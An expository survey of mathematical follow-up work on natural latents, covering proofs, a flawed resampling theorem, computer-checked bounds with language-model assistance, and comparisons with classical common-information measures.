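# Follow-up work on natural latents by other researchers

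## The conditions that define a natural latent

A natural latent is a hidden variable that accounts for everything two or more observed quantities have in common and can be determined from any one of them alone. Temperature is the usual example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated chunks gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the microscopic state of one chunk gives no further information about the other. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the mathematical theory of agents, introduced the concept and proved its main theorem. Other researchers have since shortened the proof, found a flaw in a later theorem by Wentworth and Lorell, and compared the concept with other accounts of shared information.

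Two models of the world can make the same predictions but have very different internal structures, a point the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the observables and divide the data into the same parts, but each explain the data with their own latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. Alice can't see Bob's model, so the guarantee has to hold for every latent he might use that fully explains how the parts of the data depend on each other. An answer would bear on whether a human concept has a counterpart inside an AI system, and on whether a concept from an old scientific theory will carry over into its successor.

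### Mediation and redundancy

The conditions use three quantities from information theory. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify the value of X. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average number needed when Y is already known. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is how many fewer bits, on average, are needed to specify one variable when the other is known, and I(X;Y|Λ) is the same reduction when Λ is already known.

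Mediation is the condition that the observables are independent given the latent. For two observables X and Y, a latent Λ misses it by

I(X;Y|Λ)

bits. Rolls of a die with unknown bias are a standard case: earlier rolls help to predict later ones only because they give evidence about the bias, so the bias mediates between them.

Redundancy is the condition that either observable is enough to learn what there is to learn about the latent, and it comes in two strengths. In the stochastic form, dropping one observable loses no information about Λ, so the errors are

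I(Λ;X|Y) and I(Λ;Y|X).

In the deterministic form each observable alone fixes the value of Λ, and the errors are

H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y).

A latent that satisfies mediation is a stochastic natural latent if it also satisfies stochastic redundancy, and a deterministic natural latent if it also satisfies deterministic redundancy. The two redundancy conditions differ by the last term in H(Λ|Y) = I(Λ;X|Y) + H(Λ|X,Y), which is the uncertainty in Λ that remains when both observables are known. Every deterministic natural latent is therefore also a stochastic one, with errors at least as small, but a stochastic one may include randomness unrelated to the data.

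Wentworth and Lorell draw these conditions as Bayes nets, diagrams in which arrows show which variables depend on which. They measure a diagram's error as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected number of extra bits needed to encode the variables using the diagram's distribution instead of the true one. For two observables, this divergence is given by the expressions above. The September 2025 paper uses the deterministic form, while Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 version of *Natural Latents* used the stochastic one, and this difference affects what the theorem can guarantee.

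### The exact case

A natural latent is exact when all the errors are zero. Suppose the joint distribution of X and Y is laid out as a table, with a row for each value of X and a column for each value of Y. An exact natural latent exists if and only if one can reorder the rows and columns so that all the probability sits in separate rectangular blocks, with X and Y independent inside each block. The latent is the label of the block, which can be determined from either X or Y alone because each row and each column belongs to only one block.

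Suppose S, U and V are three independent fair coins, X is the pair (S, U), and Y is the pair (S, V). The joint probability table of X and Y has four rows and four columns. Its nonzero cells form two blocks of four, each cell with probability 1/8, and S is the label that identifies the block.

If we append a fourth coin N, independent of everything else, and let the latent be the pair (S, N), mediation still holds. Stochastic redundancy also holds, because neither observable carries any information about N, but deterministic redundancy fails by one bit. Wentworth and Lorell point out that one can append such a coin to any natural latent. The coin has to be kept separate from S, though. If we instead flip S occasionally and keep only the corrupted value, mediation fails because X and Y still share the true S.

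In the exact case one can always strip such noise off again. Stochastic redundancy means that whenever x and y can occur together, learning x and learning y lead to the same probability distribution over Λ. Call that distribution c. It is something one can compute from x alone and also from y alone, so it can serve as a label. Wentworth and Lorell state without proof that this label is itself a natural latent, but the missing step is short. For any x and y with the same label c, and any value λ that c allows, Bayes' rule and mediation together give

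P(x,y) = P(x) · P(y) · c(λ)/P(λ).

The last factor is the same for every x and y in the block, so X and Y are independent within the block. An exact stochastic natural latent therefore always yields an exact deterministic one. It is much harder to determine whether a similar result holds when there are small errors. This question matters in practice because the interesting natural latents are usually approximate.

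### A noisy copy

The smallest example with unavoidable errors has two coins. X is a fair coin, and Y is X flipped with probability p. If p is not 0, 1/2 or 1, all four cells of the table have positive probability, so there is only one block. X and Y are not independent inside that block, so no exact natural latent exists.

When p = 0.1, someone who knows X still needs 0.469 bits on average to specify Y, so the two coins share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A constant latent has no redundancy error, because there is nothing about it to learn, but its mediation error is the full 0.531 bits, because it accounts for none of the information the coins share. If Λ = X instead, the mediation error is zero, because X and Y share nothing more once X is known. X determines Λ exactly but Y does not, so the one remaining error is H(Λ|Y) = 0.469 bits. The stochastic form gives the same figure, since a copy of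 X contains no noise of its own.

The errors of these two latents add up to one bit for every value of p, so the smaller error is at most half a bit. It is largest near p = 0.11, which makes p = 0.1 close to the worst case of the noisy copy for these two latents.

### A mediator determines every redund

Natural latents are useful because of a theorem about two latents of the same data. A redund is any variable that meets the redundancy condition, whether or not it mediates. If Λ is a mediator and Λ' is a redund, then Λ determines Λ'. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post on the deterministic case, compares the mediator to a pipe. If the pipe is the only channel between two places and the same piece of information turns up in both, it must have gone through the pipe.

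Aram Ebtekar, a scholar in the MATS research programme and an Anthropic fellow, posted a purely information-theoretic proof in late October 2025, which he had worked out as an exercise to understand the result. Let A and B be two groups of observables with no member in common. Then, for any latents Λ and Λ',

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(A;B|Λ) + H(Λ'|A) + H(Λ'|B).

On the left is the number of bits by which Λ fails to determine Λ'. On the right are the mediation error of Λ and the two redundancy errors of Λ'. The argument begins with the definition of conditional mutual information:

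H(Λ'|Λ) = H(Λ'|A,Λ) + I(Λ';A|Λ).

Standard inequalities do the rest. Extra knowledge never raises entropy on average, which takes care of the first term:

H(Λ'|A,Λ) ≤ H(Λ'|A).

For the second term, put B alongside Λ'. This can only add information about A, and the chain rule then splits the result in two:

I(Λ';A|Λ) ≤ I(Λ',B;A|Λ) = I(A;B|Λ) + I(Λ';A|B,Λ).

What A tells about Λ' cannot exceed the uncertainty there was about Λ' to begin with, so

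I(Λ';A|B,Λ) ≤ H(Λ'|B,Λ) ≤ H(Λ'|B).

Adding up the pieces gives the bound.

Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams to reach the same result. They start from the diagram for mediation, in which Λ has an arrow to each observable. A lemma lets them attach a copy of Λ' to one observable and a second copy to another, and each copy adds the redundancy error of its observable. Removing the observables leaves Λ with an arrow to each copy of Λ', and the error of that diagram is exactly H(Λ'|Λ). They state the total as ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_red is a common upper bound on the redundancy errors. This matches the inequality above when the two redundancy errors are equal and is looser otherwise.

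The noisy copy shows how much looser the bound is with the common ceiling. Let Λ be the constant and Λ' be X. The constant leaves a full bit of uncertainty about X, and the right-hand side is 0.531 + 0 + 0.469, also exactly one bit, so a tighter inequality would need further assumptions. With the common ceiling, the bound would be 1.469 bits, more than the entropy of the coin.

A worked example in the paper is lopsided in the same way. Carol flips a coin 1000 times, notes the median, then flips it another 1000 times. The coin's bias is unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second determines that median to within 0.058 bits, with nearly all of the error coming from coins that are close to fair. Using one bound for both errors gives about 0.12 bits for how far the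 bias falls short of determining Carol's median. Bounding the errors separately gives 0.058 bits, a calculation Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise for the reader.

Alice's guarantee holds if her latent is natural, because a natural latent is a redund and Bob's latent, a mediator by assumption, determines any redund. Conversely, Bob could use X or Y itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. If Alice's latent is a function of every mediator Bob could choose, it must be a function of X and also a function of Y, which is deterministic redundancy. The theorem has to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because a constant is a function of anything and would pass the translation test without explaining anything.

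It also follows that any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, and that a natural latent contains every other redund. Whether a largest redund exists without a natural latent is a separate question. These results tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but the theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's predictions agree exactly.

### Latents with noise of their own

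Ebtekar also re-proved the older, stochastic theorem. Its conclusion has to be weaker because a redund can include a random coin flip, which no mediator can determine. The theorem instead shows that Λ' adds little information about the observables beyond what Λ already contains, so I(Λ';X,Y|Λ) is small. Even this requires an extra assumption, which Wentworth and Lorell call independent latents, that Λ and Λ' are approximately independent given the observables, or I(Λ;Λ'|X,Y) ≈ 0.

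The theorem is false without this assumption. Let X, Y and N be independent fair coins, with X and Y as the observables. Let Λ record only whether X and N match, and let Λ' be N. X and Y are independent given Λ, so Λ is a mediator. N is independent of both observables, so Λ' satisfies stochastic redundancy. But Λ and Λ' together determine X, which is one full bit of information that Λ alone does not provide. The two latents are dependent given the observables because both depend on N.

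Ebtekar's proof shows where the assumption enters. The first step is the one from the deterministic proof, now with single observables:

I(Λ';X|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ';X|Y,Λ).

The last term is almost the redundancy error of Λ', except that it also conditions on Λ. A symmetry of three-way interaction information (the amount by which knowing a third variable changes what two others share) allows one to remove Λ at a price:

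I(Λ';X|Y,Λ) ≤ I(Λ';X|Y) + I(Λ;Λ'|X,Y).

The drawback is the dependence between the latents. Each observable contributes at most the sum of the three errors, so the total for two observables is at most twice that sum. Wentworth and Lorell used this bound in March.

Alice can always make the assumption hold by discarding her original latent and drawing a new one from its distribution given the observables, with fresh random bits. The new latent has the same joint distribution with the data and is connected to Bob's only through the data. But the guarantee then covers the redrawn latent rather than the original, which is less satisfying. A latent that is a function of the observables doesn't need to be redrawn, and the September version drops the assumption altogether. According to *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, requiring determinism from the start means giving up some theoretical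 tools, including this redrawing.

Ebtekar's restatement mainly adds brevity and slightly weaker hypotheses. His deterministic theorem needs mediation and redundancy for only two groups of observables, however many observables there are. This matters in cases like 1000 rolls of a die, where one roll gives little information about the bias but either half of the rolls gives a good estimate. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same grouping. Ebtekar grants that their diagrams still have an advantage, because the rules for combining them apply directly to larger causal structures, while an inequality alone would need a new derivation each time. Four days after he posted the proof, nobody had commented on it, including Wentworth and Lorell.

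He closes by addressing readers who may doubt that a joint distribution over observables and latents makes sense when the latents exist only in somebody's model. He suggests replacing the random variables with particular strings of data, and entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The derivations then still work with almost no changes. Wentworth and Lorell had already done this in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024), which has a version of the theorem for shortest descriptions. They used it to explain how two idealised reasoners, a customer and a bartender, could settle on roughly the same categories when each looks for the shortest program that reproduces its data.

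## Whether an approximate natural latent can be made deterministic

Deterministic natural latents give the cleaner translation guarantee, but the conditions for stochastic ones are easier to meet. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that if some latent meets mediation and both stochastic redundancy conditions with errors of at most ε, then another latent meets mediation and both deterministic redundancy conditions with errors of at most nε. Here n had to be a small number, such as 2 or 3, that was the same for every distribution. The bound had to hold for both large and small ε, and go to zero as ε did.

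Wentworth and Lorell had built an early version of their paper on stochastic latents because they wanted the results to apply to real systems, although they knew deterministic latents would be simpler to explain. A proof of the conjecture would let them use deterministic latents without losing that generality.

A biased die illustrates the difficulty. Let X and Y each be 500 rolls. The bias is close to a stochastic natural latent, but 500 rolls don't determine its later decimal places, so H(Λ|X) is large. Rounding the bias makes H(Λ|X) small, but mediation fails if the rounding is too coarse. For example, if you know only that the die favours sixes, one batch of rolls still gives information about the next. A proof along these lines has to show that some intermediate precision always keeps both kinds of error small.

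### The 2025 proof

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof with n = 9 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and closed the bounty. They begin by replacing the original latent, Λ, with Λ', drawn from the distribution of Λ given X alone. Unlike the redrawing used to obtain independent latents, this generally changes the joint distribution with the data. Λ' is independent of Y given X, so one redundancy error, I(Λ';Y|X), is exactly zero. Their earlier resampling theorem bounds the other, I(Λ';X|Y), by 9ε.

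Mediation comes from a symmetry. The new joint distribution is

P(X) · P(Y|X) · P(Λ'|X),

in which Y and Λ' play the same role. Applying the resampling theorem with the two swapped gives the same limit for I(X;Y|Λ').

Next they look for a latent that does at least as well as Λ' on every error and is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other latent lowers one of its errors without raising another. Setting derivatives to zero shows that if two values of this latent can both occur with the same x, they give the same distribution over X. Merging such values does not increase any error. Once they are all merged, each x occurs with only one value, so the latent is a function of X. Its errors are still within 9ε, and the factor of 9 comes entirely from the resampling.

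A reader of the post gave an example in which temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples, but neither observation determines the temperature. The construction draws a new temperature given the state of the mirror, then merges temperatures that make fog equally likely. The result is roughly a two-valued latent, with one value for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and another for temperatures at which it doesn't. This only works if goose pimples appear over about the same range of temperatures as fog.

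After spending most of four months on the problem, Wentworth and Lorell expected to drop stochastic latents almost entirely, except as something to search for. A stochastic natural latent is easy to test for in a dataset, because one only needs three variables of which any two are nearly independent given the third.

### The flaw in the resampling theorem

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty in a project with the research group Dovetail. According to their *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), the proof appeared just before they started, so they tried to understand it and improve the constant instead. After about 20 hours, they found a mistake in the resampling theorem.

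The proof of that theorem compares two distributions, P and Q, by scaling down most of their probabilities together. It then replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the second-order term of its Taylor series, which depends on the squared differences between √P and √Q. This approximation is good when Q/P is close to 1 for every outcome. Scaling P and Q down together makes the differences small but does not change the ratios.

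If the first of two outcomes has probability zp under P and zq under Q, with p = 100q, the true divergence stays about 2.2 times as large as the approximation as z goes to zero. The neglected third-order term carries a factor of P, which also goes to zero, but the second-order term shrinks at the same rate, so the neglected part never becomes negligible by comparison. Wentworth and Lorell had first thought that the factor of P might make the error harmless.

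Harwood and Gillen also had a counterexample to the theorem, in which the new redundancy error was more than 10 times the larger of the two original ones. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own tests and attributed them to rounding error. Harwood and Gillen ruled that out by using high-precision arithmetic. Lorell then helped to strengthen the example so that the ratio grew without limit, which means the theorem would still be false with a larger constant.

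A case with one rare event shows how this can happen. Suppose a fault occurs with small probability q, and an alarm catches half of all faults and never goes off without one. Let X record the fault and Y the alarm, and let Λ = Y. Mediation is exact and so is I(Λ;X|Y) = 0. The remaining error, I(Λ;Y|X), is q bits, because the alarm amounts to a fair coin toss whenever there is a fault. Now redraw the latent from X, which means tossing a new coin after each fault. Λ' will sometimes signal a fault that the alarm missed, and to someone who knows only that the alarm is silent this is an enormous surprise. The new error is

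I(Λ';X|Y) ≈ q · (¼ log₂(1/q) + 0.36).

If q is one in a trillion, that is 10.3 times the original error, and the ratio keeps growing as q shrinks. This example does not contradict the conjecture itself, because Y is already a deterministic natural latent with an error of q.

Wentworth and Lorell soon estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. They considered a different measure of error that sums out the latent first and counts only mistakes in predicting the observables. Redrawing a latent doesn't change the distribution of the observables, so every redundancy error is zero under that measure, and they agreed that the measure wouldn't work in that form.

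They also tried to show that errors add up tamely when one imposes several conditions in succession, which they called chainability. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the general version, but with some help from a language model they proved it for redundancy. Let Q be the distribution after redrawing Λ from X, and R the distribution after redrawing the result again from Y. Then

D(P‖R) ≤ I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y),

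where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and P the original distribution. This is true, but it falls short of what the 2025 proof needed. The redundancy error of the redrawn latent is D(Q‖R), which the alarm example shows can be far larger than D(P‖R).

The broken theorem did less damage than the first estimate suggests. The whole argument from stochastic to deterministic latents depended on it, as did the claim that working only with deterministic latents loses no generality. Without it, Wentworth and Lorell can no longer be sure that deterministic latents exist wherever stochastic ones do. But the theory of deterministic latents never used the theorem. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* proves their main properties without resampling. The translation theorem in the September 2025 paper and Ebtekar's proof of it also still hold.

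### Numerical tests

Harwood and Gillen spent the following months trying to prove or refute the conjecture. They scored each latent by the sum of its three errors, searched by computer for the best stochastic and deterministic latents for a given distribution of X and Y, and compared the two scores. For binary variables, the largest ratio of deterministic to stochastic score they found was about 1.82.

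They found it in a distribution that is exactly the noisy copy with p ≈ 0.11, where the constant and the copy of X both have a total error of half a bit. They found no deterministic latent with a smaller error. The best stochastic latent has a total error of 0.275 bits, with about 0.07 from mediation and about 0.10 from each redundancy condition. When the two coins agree, it repeats their common value about 95% of the time, and when they disagree, it is a fair coin toss. This randomness lets it account for part of what the coins share, rather than all or none of it.

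For binary variables with even marginals (each value of X and of Y has probability one half), Harwood and Gillen came close to a proof. When p is between 1/4 and 1/2, the constant latent is a local optimum even among stochastic latents, and the ratio is 1. When p is below 1/4, the best latents in their searches all had the form just described, with one free parameter, which they obtained as a root of a sixth-degree polynomial. They showed that no small change to such a latent lowers its total error, but they didn't rule out a better latent of a quite different form.

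Larger variables are harder to search because the optimiser often gets stuck in local optima. When X and Y had three values each, the highest ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few that turned out to be search failures. Harwood and Gillen called these results moderately strong evidence for the conjecture. That seems fair for small variables, but failing to find a counterexample is much weaker evidence about variables with hundreds of values.

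The gap also depends on how the errors are scored, and it is wider when each error is limited separately, as in the bounty. One reader of the bounty described a stochastic latent for a pair of coins that amounts to a noisy copy with p ≈ 0.1. All three of its errors are about 0.09 bits. The best deterministic function of the two coins records only whether both came up heads, and its largest error is 0.24 bits, a little over two and a half times as much. So the factor of 2 that Wentworth and Lorell would have liked was probably impossible.

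Harwood and Gillen also had a plan for a general proof. For any X and Y, one of three simple latents (the constant, a copy of X or a copy of Y) has no error larger than

min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)].

The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent's error were at least some fixed fraction of this minimum. They tried to derive that lower bound from standard inequalities and failed. They also tried writing stochastic latents as random mixtures of deterministic ones, but the resulting bounds became useless as the error approached zero.

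A commenter then showed that the lower bound is false in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k and are independent on the rest. The shared half is an exact natural latent, yet all three quantities in the minimum equal k bits. (With k = 1, this is the pair (S, U) and (S, V) from the exact case.) The authors conceded the point. Their three simple latents may well be nearly the best available for two coins, but larger variables can share one part exactly and differ in another, so a general proof needs a way to find the shared part.

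### The computer-checked proof

Harwood and Gillen guessed in January 2026 that an automated theorem prover might crack the problem within a year or two. It took seven months. In August Lorell announced a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, after about a month of experimenting with language models that wrote both the formal statements and the proofs. For any X and Y with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of the pair (X, Y) such that, for every latent Λ,

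I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)],

with C = 1771. In words, the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1771 times the total error of any stochastic one. The constant is the same for every distribution, however many values X and Y can take.

The theorem settles the conjecture in principle, but its constant is far larger than the bounty asked for. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so the theorem limits each deterministic error to 5313ε. The limit in the failed proof was 9ε. The theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below one bit only if the stochastic latent's total error is below 0.0006 bits. In the worst case of the noisy copy, the theorem's bound is 487 bits, while the actual error is half a bit.

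Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose, saying it wasn't presentable, so confidence in it depends on the formal checking. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but the formal statement might not be the intended one. Another researcher had formalised the conjecture by hand before the announcement. With a little code to connect the two versions, Lorell's files proved that statement too, and the result passed a checker designed to withstand deliberate cheating. Because a person wrote that statement independently, a misstatement by the language models is no longer a serious concern.

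A contributor using Claude Fable, a language model made by Anthropic, soon lowered the constant to 698, and a later contribution to Lorell's code lowered it to 96. With a constant of 96, a total stochastic error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below one bit. One might at least hope to achieve an error of 0.01 bits in data.

Lorell's experiments had suggested a true value of about 1.838, close to Harwood and Gillen's figure. A contributor who publishes code as satchlj then raised the lower bound to 1.948, so the earlier searches had missed the worst case. The best possible constant therefore lies between 1.948 and 96, and Lorell expects it to be between 2 and 5. Lorell's interest in the gap is not only practical, because if the true value is near 2, a proof that only reaches 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true.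 Lorell would also like a constructive proof that shows how to build Γ.

### Why the errors have to be added together

The contributor behind the 698 bound disliked summing the errors and wanted a sharper theorem. That theorem would keep the mediation error at or below that of the stochastic latent and bound only the deterministic redundancy error in terms of the stochastic redundancy error. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, produced a counterexample based on the noisy copy.

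If p = 0.1, the coins share 0.531 bits. Let the latent reveal X with probability 0.01 and otherwise show a blank. Its mediation error is 99% of 0.531, or 0.526 bits. Its only nonzero redundancy error is 1% of H(X|Y), or 0.00469 bits. A deterministic latent that satisfies the cap must also have a mediation error of at most 0.526 bits. The constant latent's mediation error is slightly too high, at 0.531 bits.

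Every other function of X and Y has a much larger redundancy error. The probability table has four cells, and putting two cells of the same row or column into different groups adds half of 0.469 bits to the error. The four cells form a ring, each sharing a row with one neighbour and a column with the other, and dividing a ring into groups requires cutting it in at least two places. The smallest redundancy error of any deterministic latent under the cap is therefore 0.469 bits, 100 times that of the stochastic latent. If the stochastic latent reveals X with probability 0.001 instead, the factor is 1000.

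The failure depends on the cap on mediation error being exact. With about 0.005 bits of slack, the constant latent qualifies, and it has no redundancy error. A stochastic latent can use a coin toss to fall anywhere between the constant and the copy, while a deterministic one has to be one or the other. When the errors are added together, a large reduction in redundancy error can outweigh a small excess in mediation error. The contributor accepted the counterexample and turned to a weaker version that allows some slack.

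With more than two observables, redundancy ranges from a weak form, in which the latent can be recovered when any one observable is missing, to a strong form, in which it can be recovered from any single observable. Working mainly with OpenAI's GPT 5.6, satchlj produced a Lean proof for any number of observables. The first version covered only the weak form, and satchlj later extended it to the strong form and everything in between. The constant in these bounds depends on the number of observables, so for data with very many parts the guarantee is weaker than in the theorem for two.

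## Whether there is a largest piece of shared information

A natural latent contains every other redund. When no good natural latent exists, X and Y may still share a lot of information, and a single variable containing all of it would be useful. Information theorists worked on a version of this problem in the 1970s and produced two different definitions of the information two variables share.

### Two classical definitions

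Suppose Alice sees only X, Bob sees only Y, and each computes something from what they see. Gács and Körner (1973) defined their common information as the entropy of the most informative variable on which the two are certain to agree. If we link a row x and a column y of the joint probability table whenever their cell has positive probability, the rows and columns form connected groups. Alice's answer for x must match Bob's answer for y whenever x and y can occur together, so the answer is the same throughout a group. The most informative variable they can agree on is therefore the label of the group.

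The Wyner common information (Wyner, 1975) is the smallest value of I(X,Y;Λ) among latents Λ that satisfy mediation exactly, meaning that they explain all the dependence between X and Y. A copy of X always mediates, but another mediator often has a smaller I(X,Y;Λ). For the noisy copy, a third fair coin W achieves the minimum. X and Y are each a copy of W, flipped independently with probability a, where 2a(1−a) = p. When p = 0.1, a is about 0.053.

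Mutual information always lies between the two, as three examples show (all figures in bits):

| Observables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared coin and one private coin each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy copy, p = 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Two Gaussian variables, correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.737 | 1.585 |

*Mutual Information Bounds for Lossy Common Information* (De Andrade, 2025) extended this ordering to lossy compression, where the receivers need only approximate copies of the data.

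An exact natural latent exists only when all three figures agree, as in the first row. Let K be the label of the connected group. Both observables determine K, so

I(X;Y|K) = I(X;Y) − H(K).

The mediation error of the label is therefore the gap between the first two columns. If that gap is zero, K is an exact natural latent and a mediator that needs only I(X;Y) bits, so Wyner's figure also equals I(X;Y).

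Very little noise is enough to create the gaps. Let X be a fair coin and Y a perfect copy of it, except that one time in a hundred a fresh coin toss replaces the copy. The mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the Gács–Körner common information drops from 1 bit to zero. This is because the noise gives nonzero probability to the cells of the joint table where X and Y differ, which connects the two groups of rows and columns into one, however small those probabilities are.

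### What the noise costs

A 2026 series of posts that opens with *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* connects these definitions to the two conditions on natural latents. Zero mediation error is Wyner's constraint. Zero redundancy error limits a latent to whatever information the Gács–Körner label contains, which is usually none. To see what happens in between, the series uses the chain rule to derive an identity that holds for every latent and every distribution:

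I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ).

The left side, the total redundancy error, equals the information in the latent beyond what X and Y share, plus the mediation error. If mediation is exact, the total redundancy error is at least Wyner's common information minus the mutual information. For the noisy copy with p = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.342 bits, while the error is 0.469 bits when the latent is a copy of X.

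The series then works out the whole trade-off for two Gaussian variables, whose relationship depends only on their correlation ρ. Wyner's common information exceeds the mutual information by log₂(1+ρ), so the best exact mediator has a redundancy error of ½ log₂(1+ρ) for each observable. This error approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1, but it is zero at ρ = 1, because X and Y are then the same variable and a copy of either is an exact natural latent.

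Allowing some mediation error helps a great deal at first. Let r be the correlation that remains between X and Y once the latent is known, so that the mediation error is −½ log₂(1−r²). The smallest possible redundancy error per observable is then

½ log₂[(1+ρ)/(1+r)].

The lower bound relies on Sula and Gastpar's earlier solution to Wyner's problem for Gaussians when mediation may be approximate. At ρ = 0.8, exact mediation leaves a redundancy error of 0.424 bits per observable. Leaving 0.05 bits of the dependence unexplained reduces that error to 0.258 bits. The larger of the mediation and redundancy errors is smallest when the two are equal, at 0.159 bits. This minimum rises to about 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1.

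The half bit also arises for non-Gaussian variables. If Alice and Bob each flip the same coin of unknown bias many times, the bias mediates exactly between their results. But Bob's flips double the sample Alice could use to estimate the bias. This halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her another half bit of information about the bias however many flips she already has.

However, this depends on the shared quantity having unlimited fine detail. In the noisy copy with p = 0.01, the best exact mediator has a redundancy error of only 0.035 bits per observable, which goes to zero as p does. The series interprets the Gaussian result as a sign that an AI's version of a shared concept will always differ somewhat from a human's, but calls the practical use of such measurements speculative. That interpretation seems more plausible for a quantity like temperature than for a yes-or-no distinction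 that both parties can almost always make.

When X and Y are lists of Gaussian variables, one can rotate each list so that the dependence between them splits into independent pairs with correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. According to *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents*, the best latent for a given mediation budget reduces every correlation above a common level r to r and ignores the pairs already below it. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 and a budget of 0.2 bits, r is about 0.41. The weaker pair uses 0.068 bits of the budget and contributes nothing to the latent. As the budget grows, the latent therefore loses whole components one at a time. The author hopes to test this on the internal representations of neural networks.

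The author also claims that the Gaussian trade-off settles the Gaussian case of the conjecture about replacing stochastic latents with deterministic ones, with errors that grow only in proportion, and promises a proof in a later post. The Lean theorem covers variables with finitely many values, so a Gaussian proof would add to it. The author concedes in the introduction that the real world is not even approximately Gaussian.

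### Searching at a fixed entropy

Daniel C's *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* reaches a closely related formula from a practical direction. To search for a natural latent by computer, one would like a single quantity to optimise instead of several errors. Suppose Λ is a function of the observables, and let T = I(X;Λ) + I(Y;Λ). Then

I(X;Y|Λ) = I(X;Y) + H(Λ) − T

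and

H(Λ|X) + H(Λ|Y) = 2H(Λ) − T.

At a fixed entropy H(Λ), raising T by one bit lowers both the mediation error and the total redundancy error by one bit, so the two conflict only over how large H(Λ) should be. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the identity from the Gaussian series, for the special case of a noiseless latent.

The post describes a smooth frontier along which the entropy of the latent gradually increases. This is an idealisation when the data are discrete, because a pair of coins has only 15 essentially different functions, so most entropies are unattainable. The formula also controls only the sum of the redundancy errors. For example, in the noisy copy, a latent that copies X has T = 1.531 bits, and all 0.469 bits of its redundancy error come from Y.

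Daniel C also proposed a way to turn a stochastic natural latent Λ into a deterministic one. Suppose some function Λ' of the observables has entropy I(X,Y;Λ) and shares as much information with X, and as much with Y, as Λ does. The mediation error then stays the same. For redundancy, the post uses partial information decomposition, which splits what two sources tell about a target into shared, unique and synergistic parts, and arrives at a bound of 2ε. The chain rule alone gives a better one:

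H(Λ'|X) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Λ) = I(Λ;Y|X) ≤ ε.

The difficulty is finding such a Λ', and the post leaves open whether one exists. In general it doesn't, because it would have the same total error as the stochastic latent, and for the noisy copy with p ≈ 0.11 the best deterministic latent has nearly twice the total error of the best stochastic one. A version that preserves the information only approximately might still work, but proving that it does would be about as hard as proving the original conjecture.

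### The maximal-redund conjecture

In May 2025, a month after their first bounty, Wentworth and Lorell offered another in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*. They conjectured that any two variables X and Y have an approximately deterministic maximal redund. In terms of errors, this is a variable Ω that meets three requirements whenever one counts as redunds all variables Γ with redundancy errors of at most ε:

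- Ω is itself a redund, so I(Ω;X|Y) and I(Ω;Y|X) are small.
- Ω contains what every other redund tells about the data, so I(Γ;X,Y|Ω) is small for every Γ.
- Ω is nearly a function of the data, so H(Ω|X,Y) is small.

"Small" meant at most a fixed multiple of ε, ideally 2ε or 3ε. A good enough bound would also have won the first bounty. A stochastic natural latent is a redund, so Ω would contain its information and therefore mediate nearly as well. The third requirement would make Ω nearly deterministic. Wentworth and Lorell also expected a maximal redund to make natural latents easier to compute.

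When ε = 0, the largest piece of shared information is the Gács–Körner label. If x and y can occur together, an exact redund Γ has the same probabilities given x as given y, so those probabilities are the same throughout a connected group. The group's label therefore contains all the information the data has about any exact redund, including redunds with their own noise.

Daniel C has a second argument for the exact case, restricted to redunds that each observable determines. Such a redund is maximum if no other has greater entropy. If Z is maximum and Γ is any other redund, the pair (Z, Γ) is also a redund, since each observable determines both parts. The pair's entropy is H(Z) + H(Γ|Z), which can't exceed H(Z), so H(Γ|Z) = 0 and Z determines Γ. A maximum redund is therefore maximal, and it may be easier to find because the search only requires comparing entropies.

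Small errors break the step that forms a pair. If Z and Γ each miss redundancy by ε, the pair can miss it by 2ε and no longer qualify. One of the first replies to the bounty suggested combining all the redunds into a single variable. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that this was the natural starting point but said the approximate case would need some modification.

### Two counterexamples

A commenter in the thread recognised the problem as a generalisation of Gács–Körner common information, and was pessimistic because information theorists had long struggled to define redundant information beyond special cases. They first proposed a numerical check, then sketched a counterexample in which the errors of many redunds accumulate.

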